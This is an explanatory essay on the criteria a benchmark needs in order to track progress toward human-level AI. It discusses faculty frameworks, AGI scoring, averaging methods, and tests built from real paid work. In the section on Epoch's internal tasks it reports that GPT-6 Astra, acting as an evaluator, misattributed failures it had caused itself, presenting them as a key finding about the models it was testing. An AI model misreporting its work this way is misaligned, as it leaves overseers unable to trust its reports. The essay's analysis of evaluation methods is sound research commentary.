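# What a benchmark should satisfy if it is to track progress toward human-level AI

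## What are the five criteria, and where do they come from?

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers share so that they can compare systems. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a new model, and governments have begun to rely on them in policy. People also use these scores to judge how close AI has come to human ability, which requires more of a benchmark than comparing systems does. One list of these additional requirements has five criteria: comprehensiveness, practicality, discriminability, accessibility and extendibility.

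### The parts of a benchmark

An item is a single question or task. Clark and Etzioni (2016), in *My Computer Is an Honor Student — But How Intelligent Is It?*, reproduce one from a New York State science exam for nine- and ten-year-olds: which conducts electricity best, a wax crayon, a plastic spoon, a rubber eraser or an iron nail? A test set is a collection of such items. The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number, here the percentage of items it gets right. With four options per item, random guessing gets about 25 percent right, so a score of 30 percent is only slightly better than guessing. This is one reason Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, a checklist of 46 marks of benchmark quality, ask developers to publish the scores of random guessing and of humans alongside their results.

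The human score, or human baseline, is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same items. The description matters as much as the number because "humans score 80 percent" could refer to paid online volunteers or to professors of physics.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that a set of items and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as its common way of comparing methods. Popularity creates two problems. The first is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of web text, which can include published exams, so a model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose items the organisers keep from developers and the public.

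The other problem is saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as the point where the best models score near the highest level observed on the benchmark and their scores are no longer statistically distinguishable. Systems can pass the human baseline before a benchmark is saturated. If people average 80 percent on a test and two systems score 85 and 93, both have passed the human average, but the test may still show which system is better.

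### From ranking systems to tracking progress

Benchmarks began as a way to help people buy computers. Raji and colleagues recount that in 1962 a company started publishing reports that compared computers from different vendors on a few prototype tasks, so buyers did not have to weigh every feature of every machine. In the 1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped bring a similar idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Researchers received a public set of training data, enrolled as competitors and submitted their systems to a referee for scoring. They could now run an evaluation every hour instead of updating their results twice a year.

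These tasks were narrow and useful in themselves. If one program transcribes speech with fewer errors than another, it is the better transcriber, and we can judge that without a theory of intelligence. Progress toward human-level AI is a much vaguer target, and Raji and colleagues object to how the field has extended the old method to it. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a group of English-language tests. Researchers came to treat high scores on both as milestones toward general ability, although, in Raji and colleagues' view, the builders of such benchmarks mostly chose whatever tasks they had available. They compare these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street picture book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world, but has rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that leads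 outside.

Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability. That seems too strong, at least as a reason to give up trying. No opinion poll contains the whole electorate either, but some polls are far better than others. Raji and colleagues themselves say that the builders of a more credible benchmark would choose its tasks systematically, or by reference to a theory of the abilities in question.

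In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind draw on psychology and neuroscience to divide human cognition into ten faculties. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI with the breadth of human ability.) Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. They argue for testing all ten because a system with a serious weakness in any one would probably fail at some real-world task that most people manage. Strong reasoning, for example, does not make up for a memory that loses track of a task after an hour. A benchmark for one skill cannot reveal weaknesses in the others, however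 well it ranks systems on that skill.

A benchmark that tracks progress must also place this year's systems on the same scale as people and systems from several years ago, whereas a ranking only has to be right when someone consults it. The benchmark therefore needs some items easy enough for early systems to solve and others hard enough to challenge later ones, as well as a way to add new items when old ones leak or stop being difficult.

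### What "human-level" can mean

"Human-level AI" could refer to many thresholds rather than one, as a proposal by Burnell and colleagues shows. They would give AI systems and a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools, then calculate the percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty. The sample would consist of adults who represent the general population and have finished upper secondary school or its equivalent.

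One possible line is the median adult. On their account, a system that falls below the median on even one faculty has a significant cognitive weakness, while a system above it on all ten can match at least half the sample and should do well in many real settings. This is a stricter requirement than "as good as the average person". If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

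Matching the full range of human ability is a much higher standard. Burnell and colleagues approximate it as scoring at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which means matching almost everyone in the sample on each one. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They also warn that no practical sample, however representative, is likely to include the full range of human ability.

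That warning applies to a third meaning, the expert. A representative sample of a thousand adults will include very few organic chemists or tax lawyers. In such fields, even the top one percent of the sample may know less than an ordinary practitioner, so measuring "expert-level" performance requires recruiting experts and testing them separately. One practitioner interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how people who work with AI read benchmarks, found a different comparison useful, between a model's capability and the time a human would need for a similar task.

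School exams come with human results for comparison, but those results describe a particular group of people. China's college entrance exam, the Gaokao, has 12 million candidates a year according to *AGIEval* (2023), a benchmark assembled from admission and professional exams. These candidates are mostly teenagers who have spent years preparing for this one test. They also don't all take the same papers. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (2023) explains that the exam has a science stream and a humanities stream, with different mathematics papers. A system that takes every paper is therefore compared with two populations, neither of which sat the whole set. Scoring above the student average shows how a system compares with these students, but it doesn't show that the system is "human-level" in any of the other senses.

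### An earlier list

The five criteria come from Clark and Etzioni, both then at the Allen Institute for AI, who were looking for a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They wanted a test to be clearly measurable, graduated in difficulty, not gameable, ambitious but realistic, and motivating. Well before language models could pass standardized exams, Clark and Etzioni argued that these exams met all five criteria and were also accessible and easy to understand.

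Their own results show how the difficulty rises with grade level. Their program Aristo scored 75 percent on fourth-grade science questions, 63 percent on eighth-grade ones and 41 percent on twelfth-grade ones, counting only multiple-choice questions without diagrams. These scores are now out of date, but developers want this pattern because a weak system gets some credit and a strong one still has room to improve. As evidence that the tests motivate researchers, they could cite a public competition in eighth-grade science, launched in October 2015, which drew more than 700 teams. The best score rose from 32.5 to 58.8 percent by the end of January 2016.

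Clark and Etzioni called a test "gameable" if a system could find the answers with a search engine or simple word statistics, without understanding the world. They conceded that some exam questions have this flaw but argued that many do not. One item asks fourth graders to choose a surface for a roller-skate race from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. Word statistics are misleading here because "sand" often occurs near "surface" and "grass" near "race". Clark and Etzioni also insisted that systems take the exams exactly as written, so that nobody could reword a question to make it easier. They knew that some colleagues expected existing data-driven methods to be enough, given more data and computing power. They remarked that this would be a startling result, and it is more or less what happened.

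Clark and Etzioni thought exams were insufficient on their own, so they proposed them as one component in a "battery" of different tests. Exams leave out dialogue, speech and physical tasks, and Ernest Davis had already objected that tests written for people skip whatever people find obvious.

Three years later, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offered a list with a different emphasis. An ideal benchmark of human-like general intelligence should have a stated scope and empirical evidence of how well success on it predicts success on real tasks. Independent researchers who test the same system should reach the same conclusion. Developers should not be able to achieve a high score by using unlimited training data, and the test should require no more practice than a human would need. Most of these requirements concern fairness between people and machines, which the five criteria hardly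 address.

### The five criteria

The five criteria probably come from Yuan and Liu's *reStructured Pre-training* (2022), a Carnegie Mellon University paper mainly about a method of training language models. According to Synced's *CMU’s Novel ‘ReStructured Pre-training’ NLP Approach Scores 40 Points Above Student Average* (2022), the paper's contributions include the release of the Gaokao Benchmark, built on the English papers of the Chinese exam, "to track how well we make progress towards human-level intelligence". The project's public page, ExpressAI's *Gaokao Benchmark for AI*, repeats that aim and promises a "comprehensive" evaluation on tasks that are "practically useful in a real-world scenario", along with human results for comparison over time. Anyone can download the data with a few lines of code, and there is a procedure for adding further exam papers. The page therefore mentions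 comprehensiveness and practicality almost by name, and the project's features match accessibility and extendibility. Discriminability has no such clear counterpart. Neither Synced nor the project page defines any of the five terms, so they have to be interpreted from their ordinary meanings and from how other researchers use them.

Comprehensiveness is how much of the range of human abilities or human work a benchmark covers. A benchmark can cover one of these well and the other poorly. A test might use laboratory puzzles to measure all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties but include no task that anyone does for a living. Another might sample fifty office jobs but cover a narrow range of abilities, because all the jobs rely on reading and writing.

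"Practicality" is the most ambiguous of the five terms. ExpressAI applies it to the task, which should matter in the world. Clark and Etzioni call the test practical because it is easy to get, score and understand. The first sense is usefulness and the second is feasibility, and a benchmark can have either without the other. A year-long trial of an AI system in a hospital would be useful but barely feasible, while a test made up of a thousand sums would be feasible but of little use.

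A benchmark has discriminability if its scores separate systems of different ability by more than chance would. If one system gets 81 of 100 items right and another gets 83, luck could easily account for the gap. Some people who ask for discriminability want to tell today's best systems apart, while others want what Clark and Etzioni called graduation, a spread of difficulty that places weak, middling and expert performers on one scale.

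Accessibility means that outsiders can obtain, run and understand a test and its results. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) uses the word more narrowly, for free data and tools that do not require expensive hardware. It lists ease of use for non-experts and clear scoring rules separately, as usability and transparency. The broader sense suits a measure of progress better, because being able to download a test is of little use to people who cannot interpret the score.

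Finally, extendibility means that developers can add items, subjects or levels of difficulty while keeping scores comparable. The Gaokao has an advantage here because examiners write new papers every year. Adding new questions of the same kind is a small extension. Adding physics to an English exam, or university questions to a school test, is a larger one and makes old scores harder to compare with new ones.

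Compared with Clark and Etzioni's requirements, the five criteria add extendibility but omit the requirements that a test be motivating and hard to game. The omission of gaming is more serious, since developers now compete over scores unprompted and the lack of a motivation requirement is perhaps no great loss.

| Criterion | Reading or readings | A question that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Coverage of human abilities; coverage of human work | What could a system be unable to do and still score near the top? |
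| Practicality | Usefulness: the tasks matter in the world. Feasibility: the test can run at bearable cost | Usefulness: who would want these tasks done? Feasibility: what does one full run cost in money and hours? |
| Discriminability | Separating the best current systems; separating performers across the whole range from weak to expert | Would two systems finish in the same order on a fresh set of similar items? |
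| Accessibility | Outsiders can obtain and run the test; outsiders can understand the test and its results | Could a group with no ties to the developers repeat the result and explain it? |
| Extendibility | More items of the same kind; new subjects or harder levels | After an addition, can a new score still stand beside an old one? |

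## How much must a test cover to be comprehensive?

Nobody can say that a benchmark covers most of human ability without first saying what human ability consists of. Some benchmark builders list mental abilities and look for tests of each one. Some sample the work that people do for a living. Others combine whatever tests are available without defining the whole, so there is no way to calculate how much of it they cover.

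The tasks in GLUE, a group of English-language tests, were chosen largely because they were available. According to Raji et al., its creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and began by discarding those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. None of the eight or nine remaining tasks tests pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence means. ImageNet's categories came almost unchanged from WordNet, an English word database that researchers in another field had made for their own purposes.

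Convenience still plays a part in what tests cover. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests behind one current index of model ability under the headings knowledge work, coding, science and "general". These headings suit a company deciding which model to pay for, but they don't come from any account of what people can do, so they don't show which abilities are missing.

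Sampling jobs avoids this problem, since statisticians already count jobs, but the resulting test covers only paid work. It leaves out things people do without being paid, such as remembering their neighbours' names, following films and noticing when a friend is upset. A test meant to cover those things has to start from abilities rather than jobs.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues' framework range from perception and attention to problem solving and social cognition, and most of them break down into much narrower abilities. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling particular events, retaining skills, and remembering to do something later, such as buying milk at the shop. It also includes forgetting, because a system that never discards outdated information will retrieve the wrong things. Some distinctions are subtle. A system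 that recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction has a learning failure, whereas one that takes in the correction but loses it by the next day has a memory failure. The list applies to systems of any design because it covers only what a system can do.

Testing then has three stages. In the first, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for every faculty. Burnell and colleagues want each task to target a specific ability, the items to stay private, and an independent party to audit the tasks and results. The tasks should also range in difficulty from easy for people to the limit of human ability, and come in several formats, because a quirk of format can raise or lower a score.

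The second stage is to collect the human baseline described earlier. Burnell and colleagues chose adults with an upper secondary education because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually acquire in school and develop fully only as adults.

The last stage combines the task results within each faculty to produce a profile of ten percentiles. For example, a system might rank at the 97th percentile for reasoning and the 12th for learning. Percentiles give the ten faculties a common unit, which raw percentages lack, but on easy tasks a small error can lower a percentile sharply. If 95 percent of people get full marks at recognising everyday objects, a system that makes one mistake ranks below all of them.

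That severity is useful for finding weaknesses, but a single mistake could also be bad luck. Burnell and colleagues warn that a generative system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. Google DeepMind has since built a test around this problem, which uses 544 simple, everyday prompts to check whether a model answers correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

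Burnell and colleagues published their framework without any results. Its three profiles are of hypothetical systems, because they think existing benchmarks aren't good enough to produce real ones. Useful tests exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but there are large gaps in four of the ten faculties: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also fully public, so contamination may have spoiled them. With the framework, Burnell and colleagues announced a public hackathon on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to build the evaluations. As of March 2026, this was the most carefully specified comprehensive test of AI, but most of it had not been built.

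Even with a complete set of tests, evaluators must decide whether to test a model alone or the whole product built around it. Modern AI products combine a model with instructions, search tools and other software, and Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test the whole package, since outsiders often cannot separate the parts. But if a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Giving the people in the baseline the same tools makes the comparison fairer but doesn't solve this problem.

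The software around a model can greatly change its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which systems explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for themselves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Either score could go into a profile, and they would lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

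There is also no proof yet that these are the right ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues leave out touch and smell for now, and they treat speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They say researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

### A definition with a score attached

A rival list, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), does include numbers. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The abilities on its list come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of human test results by looking at which tests the same people tend to do well on. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

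Hendrycks and colleagues divide 100 points equally among ten broad abilities, then divide each ability's 10 points among narrower ones. In reasoning, for instance, induction is worth four points, deduction two, understanding other people's beliefs two, planning one and adaptation one. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one point for adaptation, so it scored 7 out of 10 in reasoning.

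| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), % of full marks | GPT-5 (2025), % of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
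| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

The current version of the paper gives the last figure as 57, though people often quote it as 58. The zeros for memory storage come from requests such as summarising the ending of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia and say developers hide it by feeding models very long inputs, which works for a while but not for tasks that build up over days or weeks.

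These scores are now old. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. On an index of model capability from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores 162.5. Scores on the two scales can't be converted, so the rise shows that the 57 is out of date but not what should replace it. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society compared the model's results with the many tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. It found evidence on several dimensions, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others.

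The two lists of ten also differ. Burnell and colleagues' list, from Google DeepMind, includes metacognition as a faculty, but Hendrycks and colleagues' list has no heading for it. Social skill is one of Google DeepMind's ten faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across common sense, image captioning and reasoning. They include speed but leave out movement and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and motors. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a standard version of the human theory with 16 broad abilities. The AI version drops six of these, mostly physical or sensory ones. A test can therefore cover everything on one respectable list and still miss abilities on another.

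### What an average hides

When a test covers ten abilities, people will want to combine the scores into a single number. Suppose one system scores 58 on all ten, while another scores 100 on five, 20 on four and 0 on the last. Both average 58, because an ordinary average lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, allows much less of this. It is 58 for the first system and 0 for the second, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

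However, if the uneven system raises its zero to a single point out of 100, its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 33, which makes the geometric mean hardly a steady guide to progress.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between the two. Both belong to a family called generalised means, with one adjustable number, p:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

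Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The even system still scores 58, because its ten scores are equal and so every mean gives the same result. The uneven system drops to a little over 20.

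The method gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. Both figures are far below the ordinary averages, but the ratio between them is larger than the ratio between the averages, so a reader who cares about the rate of progress would find the stricter measure more encouraging.

Fourati defends the measure by arguing that abilities depend on one another. Poor working memory holds back reasoning, and a machine is often only as good as its weakest part. This is plausible, and it explains why an average of 57 can give the wrong impression. His evidence is weaker. He points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard reasoning puzzles, and that these scores are closer to the model's 24 percent than to 58 percent. But the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human ability are different quantities, and a harder or easier set of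 puzzles would have changed how closely they matched. He also tried the method on 17 existing benchmarks and four newer models, and again found that models with similar averages differed in how even their scores were.

A more serious problem is that the geometric mean depends heavily on one cell of the table. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and reports 16. That figure is consistent with a replacement of one millionth of full marks. One thousandth would have given about 31, and one billionth about 8. The final coherence score is less sensitive, and would still be about 22 without any replacement.

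The coherence score is very sensitive, however, to how the list divides up the mind. The 16-ability version of the human theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues separate them, perhaps for good reason, and GPT-5 gets 0 for storage and 40 for retrieval. Combining them into one ability with a score of 20, and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally, raises the ordinary average from 57 to 61 and the coherence score from 24 to about 54, although the model's answers are the same.

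Psychologists did not choose these boundaries and weights with AI in mind, so someone has to decide how to adapt them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore argues that anyone who scores AI this way should disclose how they adapted and weighted the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 percent overall with no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the profile alongside the total, which seems right because readers can then see the zero and decide how much it matters.

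### Can any fixed test stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues' objection would apply whichever mean is used. They argue that a dataset always comes from particular people, places and times, whereas a claim of general ability is supposed to hold everywhere. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45 percent of the images came from the United States and about one percent each from China and India. If its creators had searched in Hindi instead of English, they would have collected very different pictures of weddings and even spices.

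More data would help with that, but Raji and colleagues do not think it would solve the problem. People have to label the items, so quality suffers as a dataset grows. Some of what a general test must cover is also open-ended, such as the knowledge of the world a reader needs to understand a text, whereas the grammar of a language is fairly self-contained. This is why they say adding rooms will not fix the museum that claims to hold everything. They would reserve benchmarks for specific tasks with a clear context, and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or writing items designed to break it.

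Better sampling would answer part of this objection, but the rest is harder to dismiss. An opinion poll can rely on a thousand people because pollsters have a defined population and can sample it more or less at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks a human mind can do, so test builders can't sample from one, and a margin of error calculated from a test's items doesn't account for the tasks its builders never thought of.

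The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues lists tasks in words, with examples, and lets evaluators use the best tests available at the time. Solving a particular dataset is usually necessary for credit but not enough. This makes the definition harder to outgrow or train for, but they accept that different graders can arrive at different scores. A difference in score between this year's model and one from three years ago can therefore partly reflect a difference between graders.

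In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) treats whole sets of tests as points in a space, with similar sets close together. If a system's score can change by at most L points for each unit of distance, then its scores on two sets at distance d differ by at most L × d points. With enough sets spread across a region, evaluators could know the system's approximate score everywhere in it without running every possible test. Chojecki also rates a system on each family of abilities by its worst result, so that a good result elsewhere in the family cannot hide a failure.

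If the assumption holds, a finite test can represent an unlimited range of tasks. The assumption is doubtful for current AI, and Chojecki notes that a system may excel on one dataset and fail badly on nearby tasks. In that case L is very large and the guarantee is close to worthless. Chojecki reports no data. Someone would also still have to decide which tasks count as neighbours and where the region ends, and Raji and colleagues say nobody can draw that boundary around "all the tasks a person can do".

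A more modest defence is that a profile claims less than a single score, which is true in one respect. Someone who publishes ten numbers doesn't imply that excellent mathematics makes up for an absent memory, and doesn't have to choose how to average them. But each number is still used to make a general claim. A score for "visual processing" rests on a limited set of images and is used to represent sight in general, which is the same step that Raji and colleagues criticise in ImageNet. They explicitly set artificial general intelligence aside and wrote about broad claims for single abilities such as vision and language, so splitting one big claim into ten produces ten claims of the kind they criticised. Profiles also tend to be reduced to a single verdict, because a rule such as "above the human median on all ten" turns them into a pass or a fail.

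The profile is still at least partly useful because it takes less evidence to show that a system falls short of human ability than to show that it has reached it. One thing that most people can do and the system cannot is enough to show a shortfall, provided the test was fair, so even a narrow benchmark can be enough. Showing that a system has reached human level requires ruling out such weaknesses everywhere, so any gaps in coverage weaken the claim.

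## Does "practical" mean useful in the world or cheap to run?

Two recent tests show that usefulness and feasibility, the two senses of "practical", can differ widely. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe SpireClimb, in which AI systems play Slay the Spire, a difficult deck-building video game. The game records whether a run was won, so nobody has to pay an expert to grade it. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty. But few people need an AI to win this game for them, so the result matters mainly if it predicts how well a system would do other work on a computer.

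The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, tests useful work but is hard to run. Systems attempt real freelance projects, such as redesigning a client's engagement ring around a different stone, so somebody wanted the work done. But a single attempt can take up to 24 hours, and a person then has to open the files and judge them.

### Tests made from paid work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index to measure how often AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps, can finish a freelance job well enough for a paying client. It contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's profile of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, reports that the projects span 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation.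 The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, but some very long ones raise the mean to 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

For each project, the agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered. The headline score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The human baseline is one person per project. Another competent freelancer would probably lose some of these comparisons too, so an agent could reach human level well before it scored 100 percent.

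When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from mid-2026: 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. An earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the run. 新智元 adds that the score would still have been 14.6 percent if the model had failed all the missing projects.

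Better models explain only part of this fast rise. The newer models also had better software around them, including a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 had three times the spending limit of the other two because its maker charges more for each word it processes. The higher limit seems fair for measuring what the best system can do, but less fair for comparing what systems can do for the same money.

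Long projects were no harder for the models than short ones. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours. For freelance work, at least, this counts against rating a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person.

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, also uses tasks with economic value and has experts from the relevant industries grade the results. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham review it with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, and expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Transformer's *AI models are getting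 really good at things you do at work* gives examples of what GDPval leaves out, such as going to meetings and building trust with clients over years. OpenAI concedes much of this and presents GDPval as a guide to which routine tasks AI can take on.

The limitation probably matters less for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers often do receive a brief and return a file. An employee has to find out what needs doing, whom to ask and when to stop, and a benchmark author who writes a clear brief has already done part of that work.

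Test builders also disagree about whose work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations, as GDPval and similar tests do. They want to track the fields where the strongest models will make the most difference, so their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. This may be a good guide for someone deciding where to spend money on AI, but it is worse as a measure of human-level ability because it leaves out most people's work.

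### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

An organisation can test AI on its own staff's work, which avoids arguments about other people's jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed using tasks that staff perform regularly and repeating the test to see how quickly AI improves. Epoch AI has since expanded the idea to 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

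Graders scored the output against a list of the points they would expect an employee to meet, so 100 percent means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because the points it earns may be the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, an error that would make a manager send the work back even if the rest were good.

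Epoch tested six models again in November, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie for first place in Epoch's index of benchmark results.

"None on any task" is less damning than it sounds. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and dropping the tasks AI has mastered leaves a test of things it can't do. The models also worked under harsher conditions than most employees, who can ask a question or hand in a second draft. The result depends heavily on the standard, since two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data center.

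The gap between the two leaders is harder to dismiss. An index can hide different strengths, just as an average of ability scores can. Lee shows this for the previous generation in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, partly because of its record 170 in mathematics. But it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so a company that used the overall score to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one for that job.

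The index may barely measure some of what Epoch tested, so different strengths within the index can't explain everything. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. In Epoch's research tasks, Hong found that models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. A model can have all these weaknesses without losing marks on a test where every question has one right answer.

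However, the 17-point gap isn't enough to conclude that Fable 5.2 is better at work overall, because with so few tasks and one attempt at each, part of the gap could be luck. Kan and colleagues also rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, so which model comes out ahead depends on which test of valuable work is used. The tie on the index shows that the two models do about equally well on benchmarks in general, but it is little help to a particular employer choosing between them.

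For *More than Marketing?*, researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, including academics, policy analysts and product developers. The academics generally thought public benchmarks were good enough to track research progress. People in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, including ones they had built. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but deployment required more than a high score.

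Based on the interviews, the researchers recommended tests that resemble real use, draw on experts in the field, state clearly what they measure and show trade-offs instead of a single score. Nineteen interviews is a small sample, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's. But the interviewees mostly complained that the tests differed from real work, and Epoch's results suggest that they still do. The paper also cites a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which performed as well as their measured accuracy had led people to expect.

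A test of useful work can't replace a test of abilities, though. If a system fails the engagement ring task, the failure alone doesn't show whether it misread the photograph, planned badly or forgot part of the brief. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed testing the ten faculties, therefore want both kinds of test. They expect ability tests to help explain failures, and tests of complete tasks to help people decide where to use a system.

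### What a full run costs

A benchmark made from paid work can be expensive to build. The projects in the Remote Labor Index represent more than 6,000 hours of professional labour and are worth $144,000. A team that commissioned a similar set today would need to spend roughly that much before testing any models.

Running the models is now expensive too. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index. The model generated 275 million tokens (words or pieces of words), almost four times as many as the median system. At $40 per million tokens, the output alone comes to $11,000.

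For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety limited spending to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Running all 240 projects could cost up to $12,000, or $36,000 for Fable 5, although many projects finish below the limit. Each agent also needs a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, and sometimes a powerful graphics chip.

Those prices are for one run, which may not be enough. Burnell and colleagues warn that results vary between repetitions. This variation is greatest on complex tasks with many steps, which are also the most expensive to repeat. Five runs of Fable 5 at the full limit would cost $180,000. Using fewer projects would be cheaper but make the score less precise.

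Human grading has to be paid for again with every new model, whereas the test is built only once. As a rough illustration, if one judge spends an hour on each project and earns $50 an hour, grading all 240 costs $12,000. Three judges per project would raise that to $36,000, as much as the most expensive run.

These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, but they could use up a university group's entire evaluation budget. A group with less money can test cheaper models, run each one once or rely on the scores that developers publish. Anyone who wants a model scored on the Remote Labor Index also has to contact Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations.

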